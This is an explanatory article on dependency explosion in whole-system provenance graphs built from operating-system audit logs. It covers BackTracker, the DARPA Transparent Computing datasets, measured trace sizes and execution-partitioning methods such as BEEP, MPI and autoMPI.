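# Dependency explosion in whole-system provenance graphs

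## How investigators build and trace a provenance graph

Security investigators build a provenance graph from an operating system's logs to show what happened on a computer. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections. Its edges are timestamped events that could have carried information from one node to another, such as a program reading a file. If the logs cover every process on the machine from start-up onwards, the graph gives whole-system provenance. After a break-in, investigators use the graph to find out how the attacker got in and what the attacker did next. They start at a suspicious event, called the point of interest, and follow the edges back to whatever could have caused it (a backward trace). They then follow the edges forward from the entry point to whatever it could have affected (a forward trace).

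These traces tend to grow large because logs don't record what happens inside a program. The investigator therefore has to assume that each of a program's outputs depends on all of its earlier inputs. On a busy machine, that assumption can link an attack to a large share of all activity. Researchers call this dependency explosion, or sometimes dependence explosion.

### From log lines to a graph

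Programs normally use the disk and the network by asking the kernel, the core of the operating system, to act for them. Each request, such as opening a file, reading from it, starting another process or connecting to an address, is a system call. An audit log is the operating system's record of these events. Many research tools take their input from the logging system that comes with Linux (the Linux Audit Subsystem) or Windows (Event Tracing for Windows). *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reduces a log entry to four things: the subject that acted, the object it acted on, the time, and the operation.

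Suppose that someone attacks a web server, and that the log for the period boils down to six entries. (A shell is a program that runs commands; a web server rarely has a good reason to start one.)

| Time | Log entry | Edge in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web server receives data from connection A | connection A → web server |
| 2 | Web server starts a shell | web server → shell |
| 3 | Shell writes the file `tool` | shell → `tool` |
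| 4 | Backup program reads `tool` | `tool` → backup program |
| 5 | Web server receives data from connection B | connection B → web server |
| 6 | Shell writes the file `login` | shell → `login` |

Each entry becomes one edge, which points in the direction that information flows. When a process reads a file, the edge runs from the file to the process, even though the process is the one acting. When a process starts another, the edge runs from parent to child, because the child starts with data from the parent's memory.

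In any trace, one event can depend on another only if a path of events in increasing time order joins them. Suppose one event carries information from node $a$ to node $b$ at time $t_1$, and another carries it from node $c$ to node $d$ at time $t_2$. The second can depend directly on the first only if $b = c$ and $t_1 < t_2$. Li and colleagues give the same condition in terms of an actor and the object it acts on. For file reads, this works only if the file counts as the actor, because information flows out of it. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If two events meet it but no data passed between them, the link is a false dependency.

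The backward trace starts when an administrator notices that `login`, the program that checks passwords, has changed. She reads the log from the last entry to the first and keeps a list of nodes that could matter. Each node has a time threshold, and she ignores anything that happened to the node after it. Entry 6 adds the shell with threshold 6. Entries 5, 4 and 3 lead into the web server, the backup program and `tool`, none of which is on the list yet, so she skips them. Entry 2 adds the web server with threshold 2, and entry 1 adds connection A. The resulting trace is connection A → web server → shell → `login`. She excludes connection B because it reached the web server only after the server had started the shell.

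A forward trace from connection A reads the same log from first event to last. It adds the web server at time 1, the shell at 2, `tool` at 3, the backup program at 4 and `login` at 6. Including connection A, the trace now contains six of the seven nodes. The backup program was only doing its normal work, but it now counts as affected, and so will every file it writes from then on.

### BackTracker

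The method goes back to King and Chen's *Backtracking Intrusions* (2003, with a longer journal version in 2005), which presented a Linux tool called BackTracker. It had a logger that ran all the time and a graph generator that an administrator ran after an attack, starting from a "detection point".

The logger recorded the creation of processes, reads and writes of files and pipes (channels between processes), data arriving from the network, and the execution of program files. It also recorded shared memory and files that a process maps into its own memory. A process accesses this memory with ordinary instructions and makes no system call for each access, so King and Chen treated the whole period of sharing or mapping as one long event, which for a mapped file lasts until the process exits. The time rule needs a small extension to cover such events. If an event from $P$ to $O$ lasts from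 $x$ to $y$, and $O$ has threshold $t$, then $P$ joins the graph when $x < t$, and its own threshold becomes $\min(t, y)$. This tends to produce too many links rather than too few.

King and Chen deliberately left out most of what they called low-control events, which influence a process only weakly. If listing a directory counted as an input, for example, any process that listed the shared folder `/tmp` would depend on every process that had ever created, renamed or deleted a file there. They argue that an attacker can hardly get anything done with such events alone. If a program does something drastic when a new filename appears, either it has a bug, in which case the trace still reaches the buggy program, or it belongs to the attacker, who had to write it to disk and run it, and the log records both steps. This argument is fairly convincing for attacks that install or run something, but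 it doesn't cover information that an attacker takes off the machine and uses later. If an intruder steals a password and logs in with it a week later, the trace from the later session stops at the login.

King and Chen collected real attacks with a honeypot, a machine deliberately left open to attack, running a default installation of Red Hat Linux 7.0. They analysed three break-ins in detail and added one attack of their own, which they carried out while the machine was busy with a web-server benchmark and continual compiling.

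| Attack | Objects / events in log | Unfiltered graph | Filtered graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| bind | 155,344 / 1,204,166 | 5,281 / 9,825 | 24 / 28 |
| ptrace | same log as bind | 552 / 2,635 | 20 / 25 |
| openssl-too | 77,334 / 382,955 | 495 / 2,414 | 28 / 41 |
| self (their own) | 2,187,963 / 55,894,869 | 717 / 3,387 | 56 / 81 |

In the bind attack, the intruder came in through the web server, downloaded a rootkit (a kit for keeping hidden control of a machine) and left it in `/tmp`. Later, one of the two researchers logged in, noticed the odd file and ran it out of curiosity, and it replaced several system programs, including `login`. The backward trace from `login` passed through both the researcher's session and the intruder's, and ended at the web server. The ptrace attack was recorded in the same log, and starting the trace from a different detection point was enough to separate the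 two attacks.

The unfiltered bind graph included about 3.4% of the objects in its log, which was still far too many to read. The self attack's log had 14 times as many objects but produced a much smaller graph, so log size alone does not determine graph size. Much of the clutter in the bind graph came from the researcher's own administrator logins, which a few shared files linked to the intruder's actions. For example, each new command shell reads the history file that earlier shells wrote, so it depends on all of them.

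King and Chen therefore needed filters from the start. Hiding files that processes read but never wrote during the period cut the bind graph to 575 objects. This cannot break a chain within the log, since nothing in the log altered those files. They then dropped four shared files (the shell history, two login records and the list of mounted disks) and helper processes that take input only from their parent and return a result, which left 24 objects. Dropping the shared files is riskier because they create true dependencies, as King and Chen acknowledge, and an attacker could in principle use one. The tool also let an administrator leave out whole types of event, or intersect the traces from several detection points to find the early steps they share.

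It is unclear how much the small graphs prove, because King and Chen explain their rules using the clutter in the bind graph and then apply the same rules to the other attacks, all on one installation of one Linux version. The overhead figures are easier to accept. Under the heavy load of the self attack, logging slowed the system by 9% and produced 1.2 GB of compressed log per day. Both figures were negligible on the mostly idle honeypot.

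Forward traces did worse. In his dissertation, *Analyzing Intrusions Using Operating System Level Information Flow*, King (2006) ran traces in both directions on a worm that infected a Windows XP honeypot in April 2005. The backward trace led to a Windows service process that had launched a command shell and downloaded a file, neither of which it typically does. The forward trace from that process found a second copy of the worm and the registry entries that would restart the worm after a reboot, but it also included a legitimate Windows management service and a bot that had arrived in a separate attack on the same process. This is partly because a process has exactly one parent but can have any number of children. Filtering is also riskier in a forward trace, because anything an administrator discards may be part of the damage, whereas in a backward trace she only needs to keep the attacker's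 way in.

### Where to record events

BackTracker's main version recorded events from the hypervisor, the software that runs an operating system inside a virtual machine. At each system call, the logger read the guest system's memory to identify the process and file involved. If the hypervisor also saves enough information to replay the run, investigators can later extract details that the logger didn't record.

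*SoK*, a 2023 survey of the field by Inam, Chen and colleagues, rates hypervisor recording as tamper-proof. However, King and Chen say that an intruder who controls the guest's kernel can act without BackTracker following. The intruder still can't reach the stored log, but new entries may no longer mean what they appear to mean.

Provenance tools usually record kernel activity either at the system-call interface or at the security hooks, the points where the kernel checks whether to allow an operation. The standard Linux and Windows tools record at the system-call interface, which needs only a configuration change and captures both failed and successful attempts. However, an attacker with administrator rights can usually switch this recording off, and it starts too late in the boot sequence to give whole-system provenance. According to Inam and colleagues, the security hooks cover all security-sensitive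 operations and are active early enough for every later event to be traced back to the first process. They miss some failed attempts because other checks reject those first.

Recording at the hypervisor or kernel doesn't show what happens inside a program, so a mail server that handles a thousand messages appears as one process with a thousand inputs. Only the application can record where one message ends and the next begins, or which browser tab requested a download. Inam and colleagues therefore rate application-level recording highest for insight into what a program was doing, but its coverage is the worst. Someone usually has to modify each program or study its behaviour beforehand, a compromised program can write misleading entries, and the attacker's own tools won't log their activity.

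King compares his 9% overhead for recording operating-system events with roughly 2,500% for following data through a program instruction by instruction, and the larger figure doesn't include the overhead of writing a log. He chose the operating-system level because it covers every program, including any the attacker brings along, with overhead low enough for a working machine. Most provenance research also starts at this level and adds finer detail where a tool can get it.

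### The DARPA datasets

Most later results rest on recordings from Transparent Computing, a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. *DARPA Transparent Computing Program Data Release* (Keromytis, 2018) describes Engagement 3, the third of five planned exercises, held in April 2018. Five research recorders (CADETS, ClearScope, FiveDirections, THEIA and TRACE) were each to run on a separate host. After a period of scripted harmless activity, an attack team took over the test range and imitated known and new intruders during weekday working hours, while the background activity continued. The release includes the team's account of what it did, which serves as ground truth, and a warning that data from research prototypes is "practically guaranteed to be imperfect". Engagement 5 followed in 2019 and is much larger. Based on sizes given by Inam and colleagues, the THEIA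 and TRACE recordings in Linux audit format total about 17 GB for Engagement 3 and 308 GB for Engagement 5. Attacks make up very little of such data. In the two week-long recordings from a DARPA engagement that *APTSHIELD* (2021) uses to test a Linux intrusion detector, more than 99% of the events were unrelated to the attacks. A related dataset, DARPA's *Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC)*, came from a pilot to test whether the technology could scale to a thousand machines. *Kairos* (2023), another paper on intrusion detection, describes OpTC as covering 500 Windows hosts, with seven days of ordinary activity and three more in which attackers worked on a small subset of the hosts.

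## Why a trace grows until it links nearly everything

Suppose a browser runs all day, opens 400 connections and writes 50 files, one after every eighth connection. The log records the data arriving from each connection and the write to each file, but not which download went into which file. The browser could have used anything it had already received, so the tracer links each file to every earlier connection. The rule that an output depends on every earlier input is called the conservative assumption. If the log is complete, a trace that follows this rule includes every real link, but it may also include many false ones.

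The first file has 8 possible sources, the next has 16, and the last has all 400. The number of possible connection-to-file links is therefore

$$8 + 16 + \dots + 400 = 8 \cdot \frac{50 \cdot 51}{2} = 10{,}200.$$

If each file came from one connection, only 50 of these links are real and the other 10,150 are false dependencies. The average file has 204 possible sources.

The stored graph looks small, with one node for the browser, 400 edges going in and 50 coming out. The 10,200 possible links are the paths a trace can follow through that node. Their number grows roughly with the square of the browser's running time. If the browser ran twice as long at the same pace, the possible links would rise to 40,400, while the real ones would double to 100. Restarting the browser halfway through the day would cut the possible links from 10,200 to 5,200, as long as the old process left nothing on disk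 for the new one to read.

### A second busy process

In the evening, a backup program copies the user's home folder to a server, one file at a time. The folder holds the 50 downloads and 950 documents that have nothing to do with the browser. The backup program is also a single process, so in the graph each copy depends on every file the program has read so far. Suppose it starts with the newest file, the last download. That file already depends on all 400 connections, so each of the 1,000 copies now depends on them too. This makes 400,000 possible connection-to-copy links, of which 50 are real.

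The browser's last connection could have affected only one file, but through the backup it appears to have affected 1,000 copies. The number of possible connection-to-copy links depends heavily on the order of events. There would be only 10,200 if the program had copied the documents first and then the downloads from oldest to newest.

*Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics* (Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar) describes a similar case from the fourth DARPA exercise. The attackers logged in to a Linux machine with a stolen password and ran ransomware they had named after CCleaner, a legitimate file-cleaning program. The ransomware replaced several of the user's files with encrypted versions. Immediately afterwards the user, in a separate session, backed up his home directory to another machine. A plain forward search from the ransomware process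 returns tens of thousands of nodes. Some of the links through the backup are real, since it did copy files the ransomware had written, but the search can't separate those copies from the rest.

### Where the extra links come from

Long-running programs are the main source of dependency explosion. Hossain and colleagues name browsers, mail readers and network servers, and say that such programs generate most of the activity on today's systems. The conservative assumption is therefore least accurate for the programs that produce most of the log.

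Files that many processes both read and write have a similar effect. For example, a user who opens 100 command shells one after another creates 4,950 links between sessions through the shell history file alone, which is the file that cluttered King and Chen's bind graph. The Linux login program similarly ties each login session to all previous ones through its list of logged-in users. These dependencies are true, but the commands that someone types into a new shell usually have nothing to do with the old history, so most of the links from the shell to whatever it does next are probably false. King and Chen note that tracking blocks within a file instead of the whole file would reduce false dependencies, but would take more work and probably add overhead.

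Some system services deal with nearly every program or file on the machine. *APTrace*, by Gui, Li and colleagues, gives the example of Windows File Explorer. When someone opens a file, Explorer also opens the other files in the same folder to read their details, which can add millions of unrelated dependencies to a trace. Analysts often leave Explorer out for this reason, but always doing so is unsafe because an attacker can inject code into it. Library files, which hold code that many programs load, also enlarge a backward trace, although an investigator can safely hide those that nothing modified during the logged period.

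Logs also tend to omit when a data flow ended. Suppose a program maps a settings file into its memory for reading and writing at nine o'clock, releases it a minute later and exits at five. BackTracker ignores the release and assumes data could have flowed in both directions for all eight hours. Any process that the program starts in the meantime inherits the link to the file. Events that take time cause a milder version of the problem. *Back-Propagating System Dependency Impact for Attack Investigation* (Fang, Gao and colleagues) treats event B as dependent on event A if A started before B ended. This is the safe choice when the two events overlap, but it also admits pairs in which most of B happened before A started.

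Some errors have more to do with how a tool reads the log. In *ZEBRA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) discard failed system calls, because a failed attempt to read a file would otherwise count as a flow of data. They also warn that a tool has to tell different objects apart. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so a tool that identifies a process by number alone can merge two unrelated processes into one node and give each the other's inputs. BackTracker avoids this by adding a version number.

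Logs can also lack links they should contain, so a trace can be far too large and still miss part of the attack. According to Hossain and colleagues, recording in the DARPA exercises typically began long after many background services had started, so the recorders couldn't track provenance through those services.

### Three problems that share a name

Researchers often use "dependency explosion" for several problems at once. *SPARSE* (Ying, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to the quantity of logs combined with the coarseness of the graph. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (Saito, 2025) attributes it to the size of the logs and simple linking rules. It helps to separate three problems, because they need different remedies.

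| Problem | Example | Remedies aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| False dependencies | A download appears to depend on a web page that the browser loaded hours earlier | Splitting the program into execution units; taint tracking |
| True dependencies irrelevant to the attack | A routine backup copies a file that the attacker wrote | Filtering or ranking the links by how likely they are to matter |
| Log volume | A company's computers record hundreds of millions of events a day | Log reduction; faster storage and search |

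In the browser example, splitting the day into 50 execution units, each with eight connections and one file, cuts the possible links from 10,200 to 400. Perfect taint tracking would leave only the 50 real links. Merging repeated log entries saves space but keeps all 10,200, because each file still comes after the same connections. Ranking also keeps them all, although a good ranking may put the real ones near the top.

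Better tracking does little about irrelevant activity. If the backup program copied the attacker's file, perfect taint tracking will confirm the link, and somebody still has to decide that the copy is unimportant. In *DEPCOMM*, Xu, Fang and colleagues say that activity such as scheduled maintenance and unrelated web browsing makes up most of a typical dependency graph. Saito tried to remove such activity by finding harmless patterns that recur in the DARPA logs. Between 6.8% and 39% of the activity fitted these patterns, and removing it cut the search space by up to about 52%. Even then, a graph of a million edges would still have about half a million. The method removes links because they look routine, and doesn't establish whether any of them were false.

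The volume of data is a burden even when every link is correct. Gui and colleagues recorded over 538 million events (145 GB) a day from 256 computers at one company. That is about 2.1 million events and 0.57 GB per computer per day, within the 0.5 to 1 GB range that Yang and colleagues give for one enterprise host. After three months, the company had more than 13 TB to search.

A trace can lose many of its edges and still contain just as many nodes. Fang and colleagues traced 15 attacks and then merged repeated edges between the same two nodes. The average trace shrank from about 1.08 million edges to 631,000, but the number of nodes stayed the same in all 15. An analyst would have fewer edges to read, but just as many files, processes and connections to suspect.

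### Published sizes

These are the sizes that researchers report for traces before applying their own remedies.

| Source | System and period | Traces | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Chen | One Linux machine; logs of 24 or 61 hours | 4 backward | 495 to 5,281 objects; 2,414 to 9,825 events |
| Gui and colleagues | 256 company computers; three months of logs | 200 backward from random events, with a two-hour limit | 36% over 1,000 events; 17% over 5,000; largest 35,288 |
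| Fang and colleagues | Five Linux machines in daily use, plus DARPA logs, one of them eight days long | 15 backward | 272 to 6,493,626 edges; median 69,479 |
| Ying and colleagues | Ten simulated attacks and five from DARPA; about 150 million log entries | 15 backward | Mean of 227,589 edges |
| Xu and colleagues | Six laboratory attacks and eight from DARPA; about 150 million events | 14 | Mean of 1,302 nodes and 7,553 edges |
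| Hossain and colleagues | Linux and FreeBSD machines in DARPA exercises; logs of 12 to 263 hours | 10 forward | 11 to 59,967 nodes |

Hossain and colleagues followed a mark for suspicious data instead of every possible link, so their traces are probably smaller than those a plain forward search would return. Gui and colleagues also traced five attacks staged by a team of their colleagues. They stopped each trace unfinished after more than four hours, when the graphs had reached sizes between 5,340 and 121,260.

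Several papers say that a trace typically has more than 100,000 edges, but the measurements only partly support this. Five of Fang and colleagues' 15 traces are that large. Xu and colleagues repeat the figure, but their own 14 graphs have about 106,000 edges in total.

Comparing trace sizes across papers is risky. Ying and colleagues take their ten simulated attacks from Fang and colleagues' work, yet their average over 15 attacks is about a fifth of Fang and colleagues' average before merging. The difference is reversed for an attack that both papers call "Dataleak", for which Fang and colleagues report 2,262 edges and Ying and colleagues about 200,000. Different starting events and edge-building rules could explain these gaps. Counting rules also differ. King and Chen count repeated events from one object to another only once, whereas Fang and colleagues' first figures include the repeats.

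Within one set of measurements, the spread of trace sizes is more informative than the average. Seven of Fang and colleagues' traces have fewer than 21,000 edges, while two have more than 6 million. A simple model helps explain the difference. Suppose each node in a trace leads, on average, to $b$ new ones. If $b$ is below 1, the trace stops after about $1/(1-b)$ nodes, for example 5 nodes when $b = 0.8$. If $b$ is above 1, the trace will probably keep growing until it runs out of connected activity in the log. Real graphs branch much less evenly, and one busy process can be enough to turn a small trace into a huge one.

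The two largest traces seem to fit this pattern. In one attack, the attacker hid a malicious download among the user's ordinary files, and in the other, copied sensitive information into a hidden file. The first trace contains 194,208 nodes and 35,203 possible entry points, and the second contains 195,636 nodes and 35,213 possible entry points. I doubt that two unrelated histories would be this similar by chance.

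 Both traces probably ran into the same busy processes and took in the same earlier activity from there.

### Is everything linked to everything?

The measured traces don't literally link nearly everything. King and Chen's four unfiltered traces reached between 0.03% and 3.4% of the objects in their logs, and between 0.006% and 0.8% of the events. A randomly chosen event often has a fairly short history. In Gui and colleagues' test, nearly two thirds of the traces from random events collected no more than 1,000 events, on a network that recorded half a billion a day. Some of those traces might have grown further, since 36% of all the runs hit the two-hour limit.

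Fang and colleagues' largest trace has about 6.5 million edges, and the logs from their own machines contain about 100 million events, which suggests a share of 6.5%. However, those logs cover five machines and ten attacks. If the events were spread evenly over the machines and the trace stayed on one of them, a rough estimate is that it reached a third of that machine's recorded activity. The share therefore depends heavily on what the trace is compared with. A trace can cover much of one machine's log for a day even if it covers only a tiny part of a company's whole archive.

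The phrase is more accurate for the part of the graph around a single busy process. In the browser example, the last file depends on all 400 connections, and every copy the backup makes of it does too.

A trace can also be useless to an analyst even if it reaches only a small share of the system. An analyst reading one edge per second would need about 19 hours to read Fang and colleagues' median trace, while Ying and colleagues give ten minutes as the optimal time for an investigation. In the attack with the hidden download, only 12 of about 3.3 million edges (after merging) belonged to the attack, and only two of the 35,203 possible entry points were the attacker's.

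## Splitting a program into execution units by modifying it

The browser example produces 10,150 false dependencies because the graph has a single node for a whole day of browsing. Execution partitioning divides a long-running process into execution units, each covering the work on one request or task, and treats each unit as a separate process. The conservative assumption then applies only within a unit. The hard part is finding the boundaries between units. One solution is to modify the program to log them.

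### Finding the loops

Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013) presented a tool of this kind, called BEEP, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. BEEP works on binaries, the compiled form in which users normally receive software, so it doesn't need the source code. Long-running programs commonly spend most of their time in a loop that waits for an event (such as a network request or a key press), handles it, and waits again. Lee and colleagues found such loops in all 94 popular Linux programs they examined, from web servers to video players. One pass through the loop usually deals with one input, so BEEP treats each pass as a unit.

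Most loops in a program don't handle events, and BEEP has to find the few that do. Firefox 11 alone contains 25,564 loops. BEEP looks for loops that make system calls to receive input or produce output and that don't run inside another loop. The second rule is too strict for some programs, such as Pine, a text-based email client. Pine's outermost loop only switches between screens, while a loop inside it handles the user's commands in the message list. If BEEP considered only the outermost loop, all the messages that someone read before leaving the list would end up in one unit. BEEP therefore searches the top two levels of loops, and Lee and colleagues never needed to go deeper.

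Working out which loops run inside which is difficult from the code alone, so BEEP observes the program in training runs. The user supplies one to three runs covering common tasks, and BEEP records every loop iteration and system call. Training makes the program roughly 10 to 200 times slower, but it happens before normal use. Lee and colleagues trained BEEP on 14 programs. In Firefox, 1,863 loops were in the top two levels, and nine also met the system-call rule. Pine had three such loops, Apache (a web server) and Transmission (a file-sharing program) had two each, and the other ten programs had one each.

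BEEP then rewrites the binary so that the program makes a system call at the start of each pass through a unit loop. The call carries the loop's number, the number of the pass and the nesting level. The Linux audit system records these calls in the same log as the file and network events. A unit lasts from one of these calls to the next one from the same loop.

### Keeping the real links between units

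Handling a single request often takes more than one unit. Apache divides its work between threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side in one process and share its memory. A listener thread accepts a connection and puts its details in a queue. A worker thread later takes them out and sends the response. The request arrives in one unit and the response leaves in another, and no system call connects the two. If the tracer treated units as fully independent, it would lose the link between the request and its response.

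Recording everything that units share in memory would bring back dependency explosion. For example, Apache's workers all write to one log buffer, and each update starts by reading what the previous one wrote. This ties nearly every request to the ones before it. Lee and colleagues call such links low-level dependences, as opposed to workflow dependences like the one through the queue.

BEEP tells them apart during training by watching the blocks of memory that the program allocates as it runs. Each request gets its own block, which one listener unit writes and one worker unit reads, whereas the log buffer is a single block that every worker unit uses. BEEP therefore keeps an instruction if it accesses a different block in each unit and those blocks link units together. It discards any instruction that accesses the same block in several units. In Firefox, this cut the number of candidate instructions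 from 671 to 12. BEEP had to modify only two of the 12, because the others access the same blocks and would record the same links.

A backward trace works much as before, with units in place of processes. If the suspicious event is a file write, the tracer marks the unit that performed the write as relevant and adds whatever that unit read. If the unit read a monitored block of memory, the tracer searches further back for the write to that block and marks the unit that performed it. The tracer leaves out all other units, even those in the same process.

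### Recounting the browser's links

Suppose the browser has one unit for each of its 400 connections, and a separate thread writes the 50 files, each in its own unit, for a total of 450 units. The number of possible connection-to-file links now depends on which memory links the tracer follows.

| Memory links followed | Possible connection-to-file links | Real links included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 of 50 |
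| Only from the connection that delivered the file | 50 | 50 of 50 |
| From all eight connections since the last file, because one page load joins them | 400 | 50 of 50 |
| Also through a log buffer that every unit updates | 10,200 | 50 of 50 |

BEEP's results depend as much on selecting the right memory links as on finding the loops. Without any memory links, the graph would be small but useless because it would show no source for a malicious file, and too many links would undo the benefit of partitioning.

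Partitioning also has to cover every busy program along the path. Suppose the browser has 400 possible links, as in the third row, but the evening backup program still runs as one unit. If it copies the downloads, newest first, and then the 950 documents, there are 390,200 possible links from connections to copies, only slightly fewer than the original 400,000. If each copy is a separate unit, the number falls to 400.

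### How much BEEP shrinks the graph

Lee and colleagues staged three attacks and also traced 100 randomly chosen files from a day of ordinary use.

| Test | Graph without units (nodes / edges) | Graph with BEEP (nodes / edges) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the email that led to a malicious download | 317 / 354 | 18 / 23 |
| Finding the damage after a break-in through a file server | 860 / 2,135 | 5 / 4 |
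| Finding which secret file an employee leaked, and where to | 51 / 51 | 7 / 6 |
| Tracing 100 random files (mean) | 485 / 786 | 36 / 67 |

In the first attack, a user kept Pine and Firefox open for 29 minutes, received 14 emails and visited 11 websites. One email contained a link to a page that served a backdoor program. Timing alone would have identified the wrong source, because the connection closest in time to the file write went to Google. Firefox passes file writes to a separate thread, which may perform them later, and 21 harmless connections were active in between. An older method that starts a new segment at every network read lost the path to the email. BEEP's graph included both the email with the link and the website that served the backdoor.

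The paper states that the graphs in the three attacks were 40.93 times smaller on average. This figure is the total number of nodes without units (1,228) divided by the total with BEEP (30), and the file-server attack accounts for 70% of the 1,228 nodes. The graphs for the 100 random files, which shrank by a factor of 13.5, are probably a better guide to ordinary use. For 26 of these files, the graph shrank tenfold or less.

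The file-server attack also shows a limitation of BEEP. The attacker had edited the shell history file, so the plain forward trace included every shell the user opened later and most of what the user did there. BEEP correctly removed all of this because it had found no workflow dependence between the unit that reads the history and the units that start commands. But BEEP monitors no memory links in Bash, the shell used here, so it would apparently have missed a real link if the attacker had planted a command in the history and the user had recalled and run it.

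The modifications slowed the nine programs that Lee and colleagues timed by less than 1.4%. The audit log's growth ranged from 0.6% for Bash to 37.1% for Firefox, where a single click can involve many units on several threads. In the day of ordinary use, BEEP's entries made up 101 MB of a 700 MB log.

### MPI: splitting by task

Ma, Zhai and colleagues, who include all three of BEEP's authors, argue in *MPI* (2017) that a loop pass is often the wrong unit for an analyst. It suits servers, where one pass normally handles one request. But Transmission's main loop waits for a second, updates the status of the downloads and starts again, so downloading a single file produces thousands of units that each show only that another second has gone by.

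Firefox has a similar problem because scrolling a page, moving the mouse over a link and timers that refresh a page all create units. Five minutes of browsing with 11 tabs and seven websites produced a BEEP graph with thousands of nodes, and the log didn't record which tab each unit belonged to. Many units contained no ordinary system calls, so their boundary markers took up space in the log without separating anything.

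MPI (Multiple Perspective attack Investigation) splits a program by task instead. Programs usually keep a data structure for each task, such as a browser tab or an open file. Someone who knows the source code marks these structures with short annotations, which come in four types, and the compiler then adds logging code wherever the program uses the structures.

| Annotation | What it marks | Example |
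|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A variable whose change may mean a switch to another task | The text editor Vim's pointer to the current file |
| Identifier | A value that distinguishes one task from another | The file's full path |
| Channel | A variable that carries data between tasks | Vim's internal clipboard |
| Delegator | A piece of work that one thread hands to another | A request for a network connection in Firefox |

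When a Vim user switches to another file, the indicator changes, and the added code records the new file's path. Later events belong to that file's unit until the indicator changes again. If the user copies text between the files, MPI records a link through the clipboard.

Delegators track work that passes between threads. Suppose Firefox's main thread creates a connection request for tab 1. MPI stores the tab's identity with the request. When the network thread takes the request from its queue, MPI looks up the tab and assigns the thread's subsequent work to tab 1 until the thread takes another request. BEEP has to discover every such handover in training, whereas MPI needs only one delegator annotation in Firefox because all the requests belong to the same family of data structures.

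Developers can annotate several kinds of task in a program, and the analyst can choose which kind to split it by. In one test, an employee downloaded a malicious program and several harmless files from a compromised forum. Splitting Firefox by tab showed how he had reached the forum from a search engine. Splitting it by website merged the forum's tabs into one node, which made it clear that all the downloads came from the forum.

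Of the ten programs for which Ma and colleagues give counts, nine needed only four to eight annotations. Firefox, with about eight million lines of code, needed 36. From these annotations, the compiler found between 66 places to modify in Transmission and 6,867 in Firefox. A helper tool suggests structures to annotate by comparing a run that contains one task with a run that contains two. In 42 of 52 cases across 20 programs, its top suggestion was the structure that Ma and colleagues eventually chose. In the other ten, it ranked that structure second or third. Ma and colleagues report that deciding on the annotations took them "minutes to hours". They already knew the method well, so a developer new to it might need longer.

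### MPI compared with BEEP

On 13 attacks from earlier papers, MPI identified the root cause every time and created a quarter as many units as BEEP on average. It created 8% as many for attacks involving programs with a graphical interface, and less than 1% as many for an attack involving Transmission. The final attack graphs differed much less in size, with MPI's containing 92% as many nodes and 83% as many edges as BEEP's. Most of these attacks followed simple paths that BEEP already traced well.

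MPI also adds less to the log than BEEP does. With the standard Linux audit system, BEEP added 42.16% to the log for Firefox and 18.41% for Transmission, while MPI added 18.20% and 0.12%. ProTracer, a logging system built on BEEP's units, produced smaller logs for most programs when Ma and colleagues switched it to MPI's units.

The BEEP and MPI graphs differed most in size in a case where an administrator had accidentally exposed classified files on a file server. BEEP created a unit for each command and produced a graph of 962 nodes. MPI produced 224 nodes when it split the server's work by connection, and 78 when it split the work by user.

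A smaller graph isn't necessarily more accurate, though. If one unit covers everything a user did, the false dependencies within it return. In the browser example, splitting by tab doesn't help if someone does all of the day's browsing in one tab, and the count stays at 10,200. With ten tabs used one after another, each with 40 connections and five files, it falls to 1,200. With a new tab for every download, it falls to 400. Larger units make a graph easier to read but remove fewer false dependencies. Letting the analyst choose the unit size is sensible, but it only works if somebody annotated the smaller tasks before the attack.

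### autoMPI: finding the variables automatically

MPI's helper tool suggests data structures, but a person still has to find the right variables in the source code. *autoMPI* (Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, 2022) automates this step for indicators and channels. To find Vim's indicator, a user records one run that edits a single file and another that edits the same file and then a second file. autoMPI compares the function calls in the two recordings to shortlist the functions involved in switching files, then analyses their code to find variables whose values change there. To find a channel, the user records a run that copies text from one file to another.

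Alhanahnah and colleagues tested autoMPI's search for indicators on 12 programs. It found all 27 correct variables but also returned 62 wrong ones. The paper reports a precision of 72.5%, averaged across the 12 programs, but only 30% of all the variables returned were correct. Most of the errors came from Vim (35 variables returned, 3 correct) and Bash (23 returned, 3 correct). Checking 35 variables is still far less work than searching 320,000 lines of Vim. The analysis took more than two hours for Vim and an average of 16 seconds for the other programs.

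Users still have to design the recordings, and someone has to find the delegators by hand. This manual work matters most for heavily threaded programs such as Firefox, which was not among the 12 programs.

*TRACE* (2021) also offers an alternative to BEEP's training runs and binary rewriting. It describes a recorder from the DARPA exercises that finds units by analysing data structures in the code, with optimisations that make the method fast enough for a modern browser.

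### Where partitioning fails

If BEEP misses a loop, several units merge into one and some false dependencies return, but the trace keeps all the real links. If it misses a memory link between two units, the trace loses a real link and stops too early, and the investigator may not notice.

Lee and colleagues tested how much the training runs matter by repeating the training for five programs with fewer and fewer tasks. For Apache, the share of functions covered fell from 74% to 39%. BEEP found the same loops every time. It chose different instructions in Vim, but these still captured the links that the tests needed. Lee and colleagues argue that a program's basic workflow hardly changes between inputs, so a few ordinary runs are enough to find it.

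Ma and colleagues had more trouble with Firefox, which was not one of those five programs. Their training runs had never used the "Go back" button, so the trace broke off at a page where the user had repeatedly clicked links and gone back. They had to add training runs for several programs to keep the chains intact. Training therefore seems reliable for programs with a simple, fixed workflow and much less so for a browser.

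MPI avoids the risk of incomplete training, but its annotations may be incomplete instead. If a developer forgets to mark a channel, the trace will presumably lose any dependencies that pass through it. Forgetting to mark a delegator could be more misleading, because MPI might attribute a thread's work to the last task the thread served.

Access to the code is another obstacle. MPI needs the source, which rules out most commercial software unless the vendor adds the annotations. BEEP works without the source, but it can't process obfuscated binaries (those deliberately made hard to analyse), and users have to train it on each new program they install. *ProPatrol* (2018) criticises earlier partitioning methods for relying on heavy code changes or developer annotations. With BEEP, the burden is in preparing each program, since the modified programs run almost as fast as the originals.

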